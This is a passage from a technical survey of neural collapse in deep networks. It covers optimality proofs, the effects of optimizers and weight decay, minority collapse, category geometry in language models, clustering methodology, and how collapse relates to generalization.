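Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, h_ki is the representation of input i in class k, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalties stand in for weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls the weights towards zero. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, limit the sizes of W and the features instead of penalizing them, and also derive the simplex frame for balanced classes.

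Tightness follows in three steps.

1. Hold W and b fixed. The scores are then linear in h, and the cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores, so it is convex in h. This means that the loss at an average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses: ℓ(W h̄_k + b, k) ≤ (1/n_k) Σ_i ℓ(W h_ki + b, k), where h̄_k is the mean of the n_k representations in class k.
2. The penalty splits into two parts, since (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_ki‖² = ‖h̄_k‖² + (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_ki − h̄_k‖². For the points (2,1) and (2,-1), the average squared length is 5. Their mean (2,0) has a squared length of 4, and the difference of 1 is the spread within the class.
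3. Replacing every representation by its class mean therefore never raises the loss, and it lowers the penalty unless the representations already agree. At any minimum, all representations of a class must coincide.

The argument depends on the penalty. If the classifier uses only the first coordinate, (2,1), (2,-1) and (2,0) all have the same loss, so without a penalty nothing would pull the first two together. The argument doesn't use class sizes, so it also holds when some classes are rare. But it assumes that each representation can move on its own. In a real network, changing the weights to move one image's representation also moves the others. The argument also applies only to training inputs, because the model contains no others.

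Symmetry explains the even spread. Once each class is a single vector, we can collect the scores in a K × K matrix S, where entry (j, k) is the score for class j on an input of class k. If the layer has at least K units, S can be any K × K matrix. Many choices of W and features produce the same S, and when classes are balanced, the smallest penalty among them is proportional to the sum of the singular values of S. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Their sum is a convex function of S, so the whole problem becomes convex in S.

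With equally many examples per class, renaming the classes does not change the objective. So we can take a best S, rename the classes in every possible way and average the results. By convexity the average is at least as good. It has one value all along the diagonal and one value everywhere else. Hong and Ling prove that there is only one best solution, so the best S must itself have this form. Adding the same constant to all scores for an input would not change the loss but would raise the penalty, so each column adds up to zero. This leaves

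S = a(K·I − J)

where I is the identity matrix and J is filled with ones. The right class gets a score of a(K−1) and every other class gets -a. The cheapest way to produce this S gives W and the class vectors the same shape, a simplex frame, which is also why they align.

The value of a depends on the norm penalty. With λ = √(λ_W λ_H) and n examples per class, a satisfies e^(aK) = 1/(λ√n) − K + 1. A moderate penalty produces collapse, but if λ is 1/(K√n) or more, a is zero and every representation shrinks to the origin, which removes the differences between classes. For ten classes of 5,000 images each, this threshold is λ ≈ 0.0014.

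Hong and Ling also show that the model has no poor local minima when the layer has more than K units. This result applies to the model, and a whole network may behave differently.

### A theorem for deep residual networks and transformers

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, connect the model to complete networks that take real inputs. They assume the following:

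- Every class has the same number of training examples. In ResNets all training inputs are distinct, and in transformers the same context always has the same label.
- Training minimizes cross-entropy or squared error plus a fixed penalty on the squared weights, which exempts biases and embeddings.
- The network is a stack of blocks with skip connections and normalization. Each ResNet block has one linear layer, as does the part of each transformer block that follows attention.
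- The weights are at a global optimum, the lowest value that the penalized loss can take.

They prove that the last layer then approaches perfect collapse as the number of blocks L grows. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as 1/√L.

The proof relies on a deep residual network being able to move its representations with very little penalty. Suppose the state is a single number, each block multiplies it by 1 + x with a penalty of x², and the network has to turn 1 into e ≈ 2.718. One block needs x = 1.718, for a penalty of 2.95. Ten blocks need only x = 0.105 each, for a total penalty of 0.11, and a hundred blocks reduce the total to 0.010. With enough blocks, the network can therefore move every training input to its position in the unconstrained features model with almost no penalty. The normalization fixes the length of each representation, which replaces the norm penalty in that model.

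The calculation changes if each block has two linear layers, as standard transformer blocks do after attention. If both layers have weight x, the block multiplies the state by 1 + x², so x has to be about 1/√L, and the total weight penalty no longer shrinks with depth. For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues prove the result only if the strength of the penalty on every layer but the last decreases as depth grows. With a penalty of constant strength, they give a dataset on which the best solution does not approach collapse. The theorem also does not cover ordinary language modelling, in which one context can have many continuations.

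To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained networks with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. Each network was 64 units wide and trained for 5,000 epochs, with five random starts per setting. Tightness, even spread and alignment all improved with depth, roughly as a power of L in the deeper networks. Some runs on the reviews were unstable, and the averages include only runs that converged.

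### How the optimizer changes the outcome

The theorem describes the best possible weights, but training may not reach them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with about 3,900 training runs. They trained small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using six optimizers with many settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay.

The largest differences came from how optimizers apply weight decay. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Adam also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Its weight decay is coupled, meaning Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling. AdamW uses decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled step.

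For each optimizer, the table gives the best-aligned run among those with more than 99% training accuracy. Lower values are better. SGDW is SGD with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimizer | Tightness | Even spread | Alignment | Sum of class weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| SGDW | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 8.09 |

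A network trained with AdamW can form classes as tight and evenly spread as one trained with any other optimizer, but its classifier does not line up with them. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. It is a mild failure as far as separate categories are concerned, because the representations still form distinct clusters.

The last column helps explain it. The centred means sum to zero by definition, so the weight vectors w_1, …, w_K must also sum to zero if they align with the means. Under cross-entropy, the gradients for these vectors always sum to zero because the predicted probabilities sum to 1. SGD on this loss therefore doesn't change the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it from its initial value towards zero.

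Adaptive optimizers break this balance. In the extreme case, an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that in some coordinate the gradient is negative for one class and positive for the other K−1. The signs then add up to K−2 (8 for ten classes) instead of zero, and every step pushes the sum of the class weights further in the same direction. Decoupled weight decay of strength λ stops this drift only when the sum reaches a size of (K−2)/λ in each coordinate. With coupled decay, the decay term can grow large enough to flip some of the signs, and the sum can return to zero as the learning rate falls. Zhao and colleagues prove this for sign-based training with features already fixed in a simplex, but not for Adam and AdamW in full networks.

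A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from the decoupled form to the coupled one. The evenness of the spread and the alignment both improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also affects collapse. Two SGD runs with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse. So a low loss is not enough to predict collapse, even when the architecture and dataset are fixed.

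Without weight decay, none of the optimizers came close to collapse in 200 epochs. This doesn't contradict proofs that the unconstrained features model collapses even without a penalty, because those proofs describe the limit of infinite training time. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, note that the approach to such limits can be as slow as 1/log t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the remaining distance requires squaring the training time.

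### When collapse sets in

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) studied when collapse appears. Most runs trained a plain five-layer ReLU network on MNIST, first with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with squared error. Rupa counted a network as collapsed once its scatter ratio fell below 0.01. Switching the loss was necessary. Under cross-entropy alone, the ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although training accuracy had reached 100% by epoch 10.

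Three random starts per setting gave these averages:

| Setting changed | Epoch of collapse |
|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.00001 | 380 |
| Weight decay 0.00005 | 290 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 297 |
| Weight decay 0.0005 | none of three runs collapsed |
| 128 units per layer | 383 |
| 1,024 units per layer | 257 |
| 7 layers instead of 5 | 340 |

Wider networks collapsed sooner, and the seven-layer networks collapsed later. At the highest weight decay, the ratio stalled at about 0.03. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that stronger decay brings networks closer to collapse, because the stalled ratio is about as tight as the 0.04 in their best-aligned Adam run. The measures differ slightly between the studies, as do the networks and losses. Zhao and colleagues also had to discard runs in which very strong decay kept the network from learning at all.

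The ratio also depended on the activation function. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks reached 0.01. Rupa had to relax the criterion to 0.05 for tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and networks with SiLU, another smooth function, levelled off just above 0.05. A test with one fixed cutoff could therefore label a tanh network as uncollapsed even though it has collapsed about as far as it will.

Rupa proposes the average length of the last representations as a marker of collapse. In the baseline run, this length fell from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at collapse. For a given network type and dataset, the length at collapse varied by less than 8% across runs, even when collapse came much earlier or later.

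| Dataset | Five-layer network | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

The five-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 had to meet only the looser criterion of 0.05. One could not have predicted the value of 5.87 from the rest of the table, so one has to measure the length for each combination. When Rupa rescaled the representations to 0.3 or 3 times their length and resumed training, the length returned to the same value. Rupa calls this value an attractor, meaning a state to which training returns. This does not show whether the network's activity settles when it processes an image.

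The marker has limited use for predicting collapse. In all 12 runs that met the strict criterion, the length crossed its final value before the network collapsed, on average 75 epochs earlier. But the lead varied widely, the length changes along with the scatter ratio, and finding the final value requires a network of the same kind that has already collapsed. The squared-error phase may also partly explain why the length is so definite, since its target scores are exactly 0 and 1, while cross-entropy always favors larger scores.

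### When other arrangements beat collapse

Adding depth can also make the simplex suboptimal. Garrod and colleagues studied free features followed by a stack of linear layers without skip connections, trained by cross-entropy with no penalty. They prove that collapse is no longer the best solution with two layers and at least six classes, or with three or more layers and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

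The reason is that the simplex uses K−1 directions, and every matrix in the stack has to preserve all of them. If a matrix has a total size of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and spreads it equally over r directions, it multiplies each direction by only 1/√r. Multiplying the features, scaled the same way, by L such matrices gives scores with a total size of r^(−L/2).

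For ten classes and four layers, the simplex uses nine directions and gives 9^(−2) = 1/81. Ten classes spaced evenly around a circle use only two directions, which gives 2^(−2) = 1/4. Neighbouring classes on the circle are only 36° apart, compared with 96.4° in the simplex, but the circle's scores are about 20 times larger. The smallest lead of the right score over a wrong one is about 1.6 times larger on the circle, so the network's predictions are more confident and its loss is lower.

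The circle is a softmax code, the arrangement with the widest margins possible in a layer too narrow for a simplex. Garrod and colleagues prove that the circle is the best arrangement in the limit of infinite depth, within a family of solutions in which each class has already shrunk to a point. These solutions therefore have tight classes but lack the even spread of a simplex. The pairwise cosines would reveal this difference, which a test of tightness alone would miss.

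Whether training reaches such a solution depends on the initial weights. When they are small, a deep stack of layers amplifies the strongest directions faster than the weaker ones. Random weights in a very wide network counteract this, because all directions start almost equally strong and the first steps of training move towards the simplex. Garrod and colleagues found results consistent with this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using fully connected ReLU layers on top of a ResNet-20. The class means used fewer directions as they added layers, and generally more as they widened the layers. With a single layer, the number of directions was close to K−1.

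Skip connections explain why this result differs from the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues, in which depth helps. A residual block can pass its input on unchanged with all its weights at zero, so extra blocks need not add to the weight penalty, and the simplex survives. In a plain stack, every extra layer needs nonzero weights to pass the signal on. Most of the networks in the 2020 experiments had skip connections or similar shortcuts, and Garrod and colleagues point out that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest convergence to collapse.

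### Rare classes can merge

The symmetry argument fails when some classes have more examples than others, because renaming the classes then changes the objective. Fang and colleagues studied data with one group of large classes and one group of small classes. When the imbalance is large enough, the weight vectors of the small classes become identical, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. They call this minority collapse. They derived it from their model and observed it in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

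Hong and Ling found the exact threshold in the penalized model. Let there be k_A large classes with n_A examples each and k_B small classes with n_B examples each. The small classes merge when

n_A/n_B ≥ (1/k_A) × [1/(λ√n_B) − k_B]

With λ = 0.005, n_B = 100 and five classes in each group, the right side is (20 − 5)/5 = 3, so the small classes merge once the large ones have 300 examples each. With three large and seven small classes, the threshold is about 433 examples per large class. A ResNet18 trained on parts of CIFAR-10 merged its small classes at about these points. To match the model, Hong and Ling penalized the last-layer activations directly and switched off weight decay, so the formula can't be applied unchanged to ordinary training.

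Each class still shrinks to its own mean, as the derivation for free features predicts. Hong and Ling confirmed this in networks trained on 1,000 to 5,000 images per class. Classes can therefore be very tight on average even if several of them share a single point, so one has to check the distances between individual pairs of means.

Showing rare examples more often during training can prevent the merger, and more data also helps. Hong and Ling kept the ratio at 2 to 1, increased the large classes from 500 to 5,500 images and weakened the penalty in proportion. The cosines between the classes then moved towards the simplex value of -1/9.

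### Training choices and the collapse to expect

| Training choice | Likely state of the last layer |
|---|---|
| Balanced classes, SGD or Adam with moderate weight decay, long training after the last error | Tight classes, with means close to a simplex and an aligned classifier |
| AdamW | Tight and often evenly spread classes, but a poorly aligned classifier |
| No weight decay | Little collapse within a normal training run |
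| Very strong weight decay | Collapse stalls, or the network fails to learn |
| More blocks with skip connections | Closer to full collapse |
| Several plain layers at the end | Tight classes, but the means may use fewer than K−1 directions, especially in narrow layers |
| Last layer with fewer than K−1 units | Tight classes, but too little room for a simplex |
| Some classes much rarer than others | Tight classes at unequal angles; the rare ones may merge |

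## Finding categories when labels are coarse, ambiguous or absent

The measures of collapse sort inputs by their training labels, which makes sense if each input has one correct label and the labels match the kinds we care about. But a label can cover several kinds of input. Most current language models predict the next piece of text, where many continuations may be valid. Their representations may also separate concepts that nobody labels, such as animals or emotions.

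### Ten classes inside five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until well after it fitted every training image. The last-layer representations seemed to collapse as usual into five tight clusters, whose means approached a simplex frame. Although the loss did not reward separating airplanes from dogs, the representations of airplanes still lay closer to each other than to those of dogs.

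To see how much of the original classes had survived, they used the following procedure:

1. Take the training images under one merged label and reduce their representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Split these points into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
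3. Do this for all five labels, then train a linear probe on the full representations with the ten clusters as its labels.
4. Score the probe on the test images with their original ten labels, using whichever match between clusters and class names gives the highest score.

The probe was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Splitting each merged class in half arbitrarily would have given about 50%. The score on test images matters because t-SNE can show clusters that don't exist in the data. However, the procedure relied on knowing that each label covered two classes.

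A small scatter ratio can hide such structure because it compares the spread within a label to the much larger distances between labels. Suppose one merged class has subclasses at 9.9 and 10.1 on a line, the other has subclasses at -9.9 and -10.1, and each subclass has a standard deviation of 0.01. The ratio for the merged classes is 0.0101/100, or about 0.0001, which looks like complete collapse. But the ratio for the two subclasses within one merged class is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, so they are also well separated. Looking for clusters within each label is therefore useful even after the classes seem to have collapsed.

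The hidden classes remained visible after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues found them in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Whether they appear also depends on how different the merged classes are. When the researchers trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains. Classes grouped at random were much better separated.

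The clusters for the original classes formed early, before training on the merged labels brought them together. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found a similar order of events in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input described a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own label, so the labels did not indicate that red circles resemble red squares. By epoch 30, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar representations. By epoch 10,000 this similarity had weakened, and the larger models had moved towards a simplex in which all eight labels are equally far apart.

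### Why next-token prediction is different

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Each context belongs to the class of the token that comes next. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears, and language modelling meets none of them.

- The layer needs room for a simplex frame. Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, has 896 dimensions and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. A frame in 896 dimensions can hold at most 897 classes.
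- The classes should be equally common. In TinyStories, a set of simple generated stories, each token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
- Similar inputs should have the same label. More than half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three quarters of these.
- Training should continue past zero error. Most language models pass over their data only a few times, and ambiguous contexts would keep the error above zero anyway.

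The class means can still be nearly perpendicular, but their cosines cannot all be as close to zero as in a simplex frame. For K vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the root mean square of the pairwise cosines is at least √((K − d)/(d(K − 1))). For Qwen2-0.5B, this lower bound is 0.033. A cosine of that size corresponds to an angle of about 88°, but it is about 5,000 times the size of the simplex cosine, −1/(K − 1).

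Ambiguity about the next token also prevents collapse. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last representation, so two contexts with different probabilities must have different representations. A comma is likely after "Once upon a time" and almost certain after "However". A model that predicts both probabilities correctly cannot place the two contexts at the same point, even when the next token is a comma in both cases.

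Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, varying width, depth, training time and weight decay. They also trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in these copies' validation loss that each measure accounts for.

| Property | Change with larger models and longer training | R² among the 21 copies |
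|---|---|---|
| Tight classes | Improved, more with width than with depth | 0.19 |
| Equally long class means | Improved | 0.03 |
| Equal angles between means | Angles became more uneven with size | 0.22 |
| Means spread evenly over a sphere | Improved steadily | 0.49 |
| Classifier aligned with means | No consistent improvement | 0.32 |
| Nearest-mean rule | Generally improved | 0.49 |

With this many measures tested, the relationships for tightness and equal angles could easily be due to chance (p = 0.049 and 0.032). The other three nonzero relationships are stronger, but they come from a single small architecture.

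The average cosine between class means can't show whether they are approaching a simplex, because any K centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of exactly -1/(K−1), as Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. For example, the points (2,1), (2,-1), (-2,1) and (-2,-1) form a flat rectangle. Each has cosines of 0.6, -0.6 and -1 with the others, which average -1/3, the same as in a tetrahedron. The variation among the cosines must also be checked. In Wu and Papyan's larger models, the average fell to about 0.001, but the variation grew with model size.

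Their gains in tightness may also be partly an artefact of their measure. They divide the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, whereas the usual measure divides by the square. Doubling every activation therefore divides their measure by four without separating the classes any better, and the class means did get longer in wider and longer-trained models. In an earlier version of the same study, Abrahao used a measure with this extra factor and found a trend with model size spanning two orders of magnitude, which disappeared with the standard measure.

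### Measurements on larger language models

Abrahao measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The representations came from the layer before the last, on Wikipedia text. Abrahao grouped them by next token, then used k-means to sort the token means into ten categories. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B they were:

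- 80% between contexts with the same next token
- 10% between tokens in the same category
- 10% between categories

If we treat each next token as a class, the scatter ratio is about 0.80/0.20 = 4, far from collapse. The tokens are still much better separated than chance, because each had at least 50 examples and random labels would therefore give a ratio of about 49 or more. In 13 of the 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token, and this share showed no consistent trend with model size.

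Some of the variance within a category is necessary. Suppose a category contains only "he" and "she". To give "he" a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another, the model must change the score of "he" minus the score of "she" from 2.2 to -2.2. The scores are linear in the representation, so the representations of the two contexts must be at least 4.4/R apart, where R is the distance between the two tokens' output vectors. Abrahao proves a general lower bound on the variance of two-token categories, which rises as the choice between the tokens depends more on context. The bound held for all 286 token pairs tested, but it explains only a small part of the relevant variance, which was typically 21 times the minimum.

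Categories also developed differently during training in real language models than in the artificial language. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of six sizes it later rose again, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2-1B, from another model family, showed a similar peak, fall and partial recovery. So broad categories did not dissolve completely, and their prominence depends on when in training one measures them.

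### Concepts as directions and polytopes

Tokens are too fine-grained as classes for testing whether a model has a broader category, such as animals. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start by whitening the unembedding vectors, the output weights that turn the last representation into a score for each token. Whitening shifts and rescales these vectors so that they have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

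Let g(y) be the whitened vector of word y. Adding a vector v to the last representation, expressed in matching coordinates, changes the log-odds of word y₁ over word y₀ by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" over "eagle". All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with it, and with a suitable origin all other words have a dot product of zero.

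This implies a geometry for hierarchies. The "animal" vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors, because moving along the "animal" vector should not favour one over the other. The "bird" vector is the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes birds from other animals. A set of alternatives forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one concept vector at each corner. Four alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron.

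Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. For each category they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and projected the held-out 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the projections of the held-out words also fell to about 0.

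They also calculated the effect of moving from "plant" towards "animal". The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only -0.06. But the standard deviation for the mammal and reptile pairs was 1.2, so the odds for many individual pairs changed by a factor of three or more.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes are mostly artefacts of whitening and high dimension. It reports similar plots for categories of random objects and for random, untrained unembedding vectors. To see how this can happen, suppose three words have the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. An invented category containing all three words has the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and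 a subcategory containing only the first has (1,0,0). Their difference, (2/3, -1/3, -1/3), is perpendicular to the parent vector, whatever the words mean.

In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new baselines. Shuffled words did produce right angles when every word in a child category was also used to estimate its parent. The researchers then drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's words. The right angles disappeared for shuffled words but remained for unshuffled words. They also disappeared when a random category replaced the parent.

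These controls answer the objection for hierarchies, at least in this model. The polytopes are weaker evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. A better test is whether words gather at the corners, and Park acknowledges that they are somewhat dispersed. The analysis also concerns the output vectors of words, so it does not show that contexts about animals form a category region in any layer. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on concepts that need several dimensions, so not every concept has to fit a single direction.

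### Comparing clusters with human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 language models with human judgements from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The data covers 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

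They clustered the items' representations with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The input embeddings averaged about 0.45, and each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the layer by its score. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, did about as well as many modern models. Broad categories can therefore come from patterns of word use, without a deep network.

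The models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category name. In the input embeddings, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was even lower in the layers that best separated the categories. So a model can group robins and penguins together without placing robins nearer than penguins to "bird".

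The models may still contain the information behind typicality. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) trained classifiers on language model representations to predict features such as whether an animal lives under water, and found that the representations contain these fine distinctions. A cosine combines all directions into one score, so it can miss a feature that a trained classifier finds.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, because the models' clusters balanced simplicity and tightness better than the human categories did. Much of this advantage comes from the method, since K-means optimizes clusters for tightness in the model's own space, while the human categories were fixed in advance.

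### Clustering without labels

Without any labels, one can look for categories as follows:

1. Choose the inputs and the layer, and decide how to scale the units, since rescaling can change which points are close together.
2. Set aside some inputs and split the rest into two samples. Run k-means on each sample separately, with several numbers of clusters and several random starts.
3. Assign the inputs that were set aside to the nearest centre from each sample, and measure how well the two groupings agree. The adjusted Rand index does this by checking whether the same pairs of inputs end up together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Keep a number of clusters for which agreement is high.
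4. Compare the clusters with labels that played no part in choosing them, such as parts of speech, WordNet categories or human judgements.
5. Shuffle those labels and compare again to see how much agreement arises by chance. If the procedure fits anything to the labels, repeat the fitting with the shuffled labels too.
6. Run the same clustering on artificial points from a single Gaussian cloud (a smooth, bell-shaped distribution) with the same covariance as the real data.

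Abrahao's k-means clusters had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.76 across random restarts on the same token means, which shows that the algorithm finds similar groups in those data each time. Other text could still give different groups, so checking for that requires a second sample. The clusters matched parts of speech only partly, with a score of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A low match does not make clusters spurious, because they may follow a distinction that the labels leave out.

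The Gaussian comparison is necessary because k-means produces compact groups from any data. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly from -1 to 1, with no clusters. K-means with two clusters splits them near 0, which gives a scatter ratio of about 1/3. Random groups of 500 give about 1,000, so the k-means clusters look 3,000 times better than chance. A Gaussian cloud split in the same way gives 0.57, so the clusters are only 1.7 times better than that baseline.

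Abrahao saw a similar drop in language models. Clusters were hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groups, but only 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated than clusters from a Gaussian cloud with matching covariance. This comparison can understate how much structure the model has learned, because real categories help determine the covariance that the Gaussian cloud copies.

The evenly spread points would also pass the test with a second sample, because k-means would cut them near 0 again. To find out whether two groups are separate clusters or halves of a continuum, one can project the held-out inputs onto the line between their centres. Separate clusters leave a dip in the number of points near the middle, while a continuum does not.

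## Testing whether the categories hold on new data and under further training

Categories that look distinct in one set of activations may become less distinct when the network receives new inputs or when further training changes its weights. These two cases need different tests because further training can change how the network represents every input, while new inputs do not change the network itself.

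### Keeping the training means fixed

To test new inputs:

1. Freeze the weights, and compute the class means and tr(Σ_B) from the training inputs.
2. Run held-out inputs from the same classes, and average their squared distances to the training mean of their own class. Divide by the training value of tr(Σ_B).
3. Compare the result with the scatter ratio of the training inputs.
4. Count how many held-out inputs lie closest to the training mean of their own class. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats this as a weaker form of collapse, since inputs can pass without being tightly clustered.

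Class means recomputed from the held-out inputs would hide a shift of the whole class. For each class,

average ‖z − μ_train‖² = average ‖z − μ_new‖² + ‖μ_new − μ_train‖²

Suppose two classes have training means at 5 and -5 on a line, so tr(Σ_B) = 25. If the new inputs of each class have a variance of 0.5 but their means have moved to 4 and -4, their average squared distance from the training means is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The ratio is 1.5/25 = 0.06 with the training means fixed, but 0.5/16 ≈ 0.03 with recomputed means.

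### Collapse on training data and on test data

Hui and colleagues distinguish three claims about what happens as training continues. In training collapse, the representations of all training inputs of a class converge to one point. In weak test collapse, the representation of every new input converges to one of K points, possibly the wrong one. In strong test collapse, the representation of every new input converges to the point of its most probable class. Each claim has to hold for training sets of any size, which makes strong test collapse practically impossible, because even a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier.

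Researchers trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image sets until the training loss was below 0.00001. In many cases, the representations of training images collapsed to their class centres, though some spread remained on CIFAR-10 and two other sets. The representations of test images did not collapse in any case. This is a strong negative result because the researchers recomputed the centres from the test images, which makes the criterion for collapse easier to meet.

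They saw looser training clusters with larger training sets (12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images), but this may depend on their stopping training at a loss of 0.000001. With unlimited training time, they expect the spread of the training clusters to vanish at every training-set size.

The field has no agreed threshold for collapse, so whether a value counts as collapse is partly a matter of convention. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that the test value for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is similar to the training value for a ResNet152 on ImageNet, which is about 1. The training value for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is about 0.01.

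Collapse on the training data does not ensure good predictions on new data. The same review describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The networks still collapsed, even though random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images. Collapse isn't strictly necessary for good predictions either. Hui and colleagues point to networks that train for less than one epoch and never fit their training data exactly, but still match the test performance of networks that do.

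### The grokking experiment

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to separate neural collapse from generalization. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data long before it does well on new data. They trained a two-layer transformer for a million steps on half of the problems of the form x + y mod p. Its clusters began to tighten while it was still memorizing, but the loss surface became flat only around when accuracy on the other half rose.

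A loss is flat where small changes to the weights barely alter it. For cross-entropy, they measured flatness in the last layer by

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σ_k p_k²)

averaged over inputs, where W holds the output weights, h is the last representation and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A small value means a flat loss.

Flatness can matter for new inputs because changing the output weights can have the same effect as moving the representation. For any matrix A, (W + WA)h = W(h + Ah). If such changes in W barely raise the loss, the matching shifts in h barely raise it either, so a new input whose representation is close to that of a training input should get the same label. The collapse measure depends only on where the training representations lie, so it doesn't show how the output layer classifies the points around them.

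To test whether collapse matters, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and subtracted a small multiple of the collapse measure from the loss, so that training favoured loose clusters. The comparison networks trained with the normal loss and still clustered. Validation accuracy was about 78% in both cases, even though the clusters in the modified runs loosened steadily and the angles between class means drifted away from the simplex.

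They then used the same method to push networks away from flatness. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy fell:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Pushed away from flatness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, film reviews | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, film reviews | 45% | 37% |

When they removed this term partway through training, accuracy recovered to about the ordinary level. But they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay at that point, which may have contributed to the recovery.

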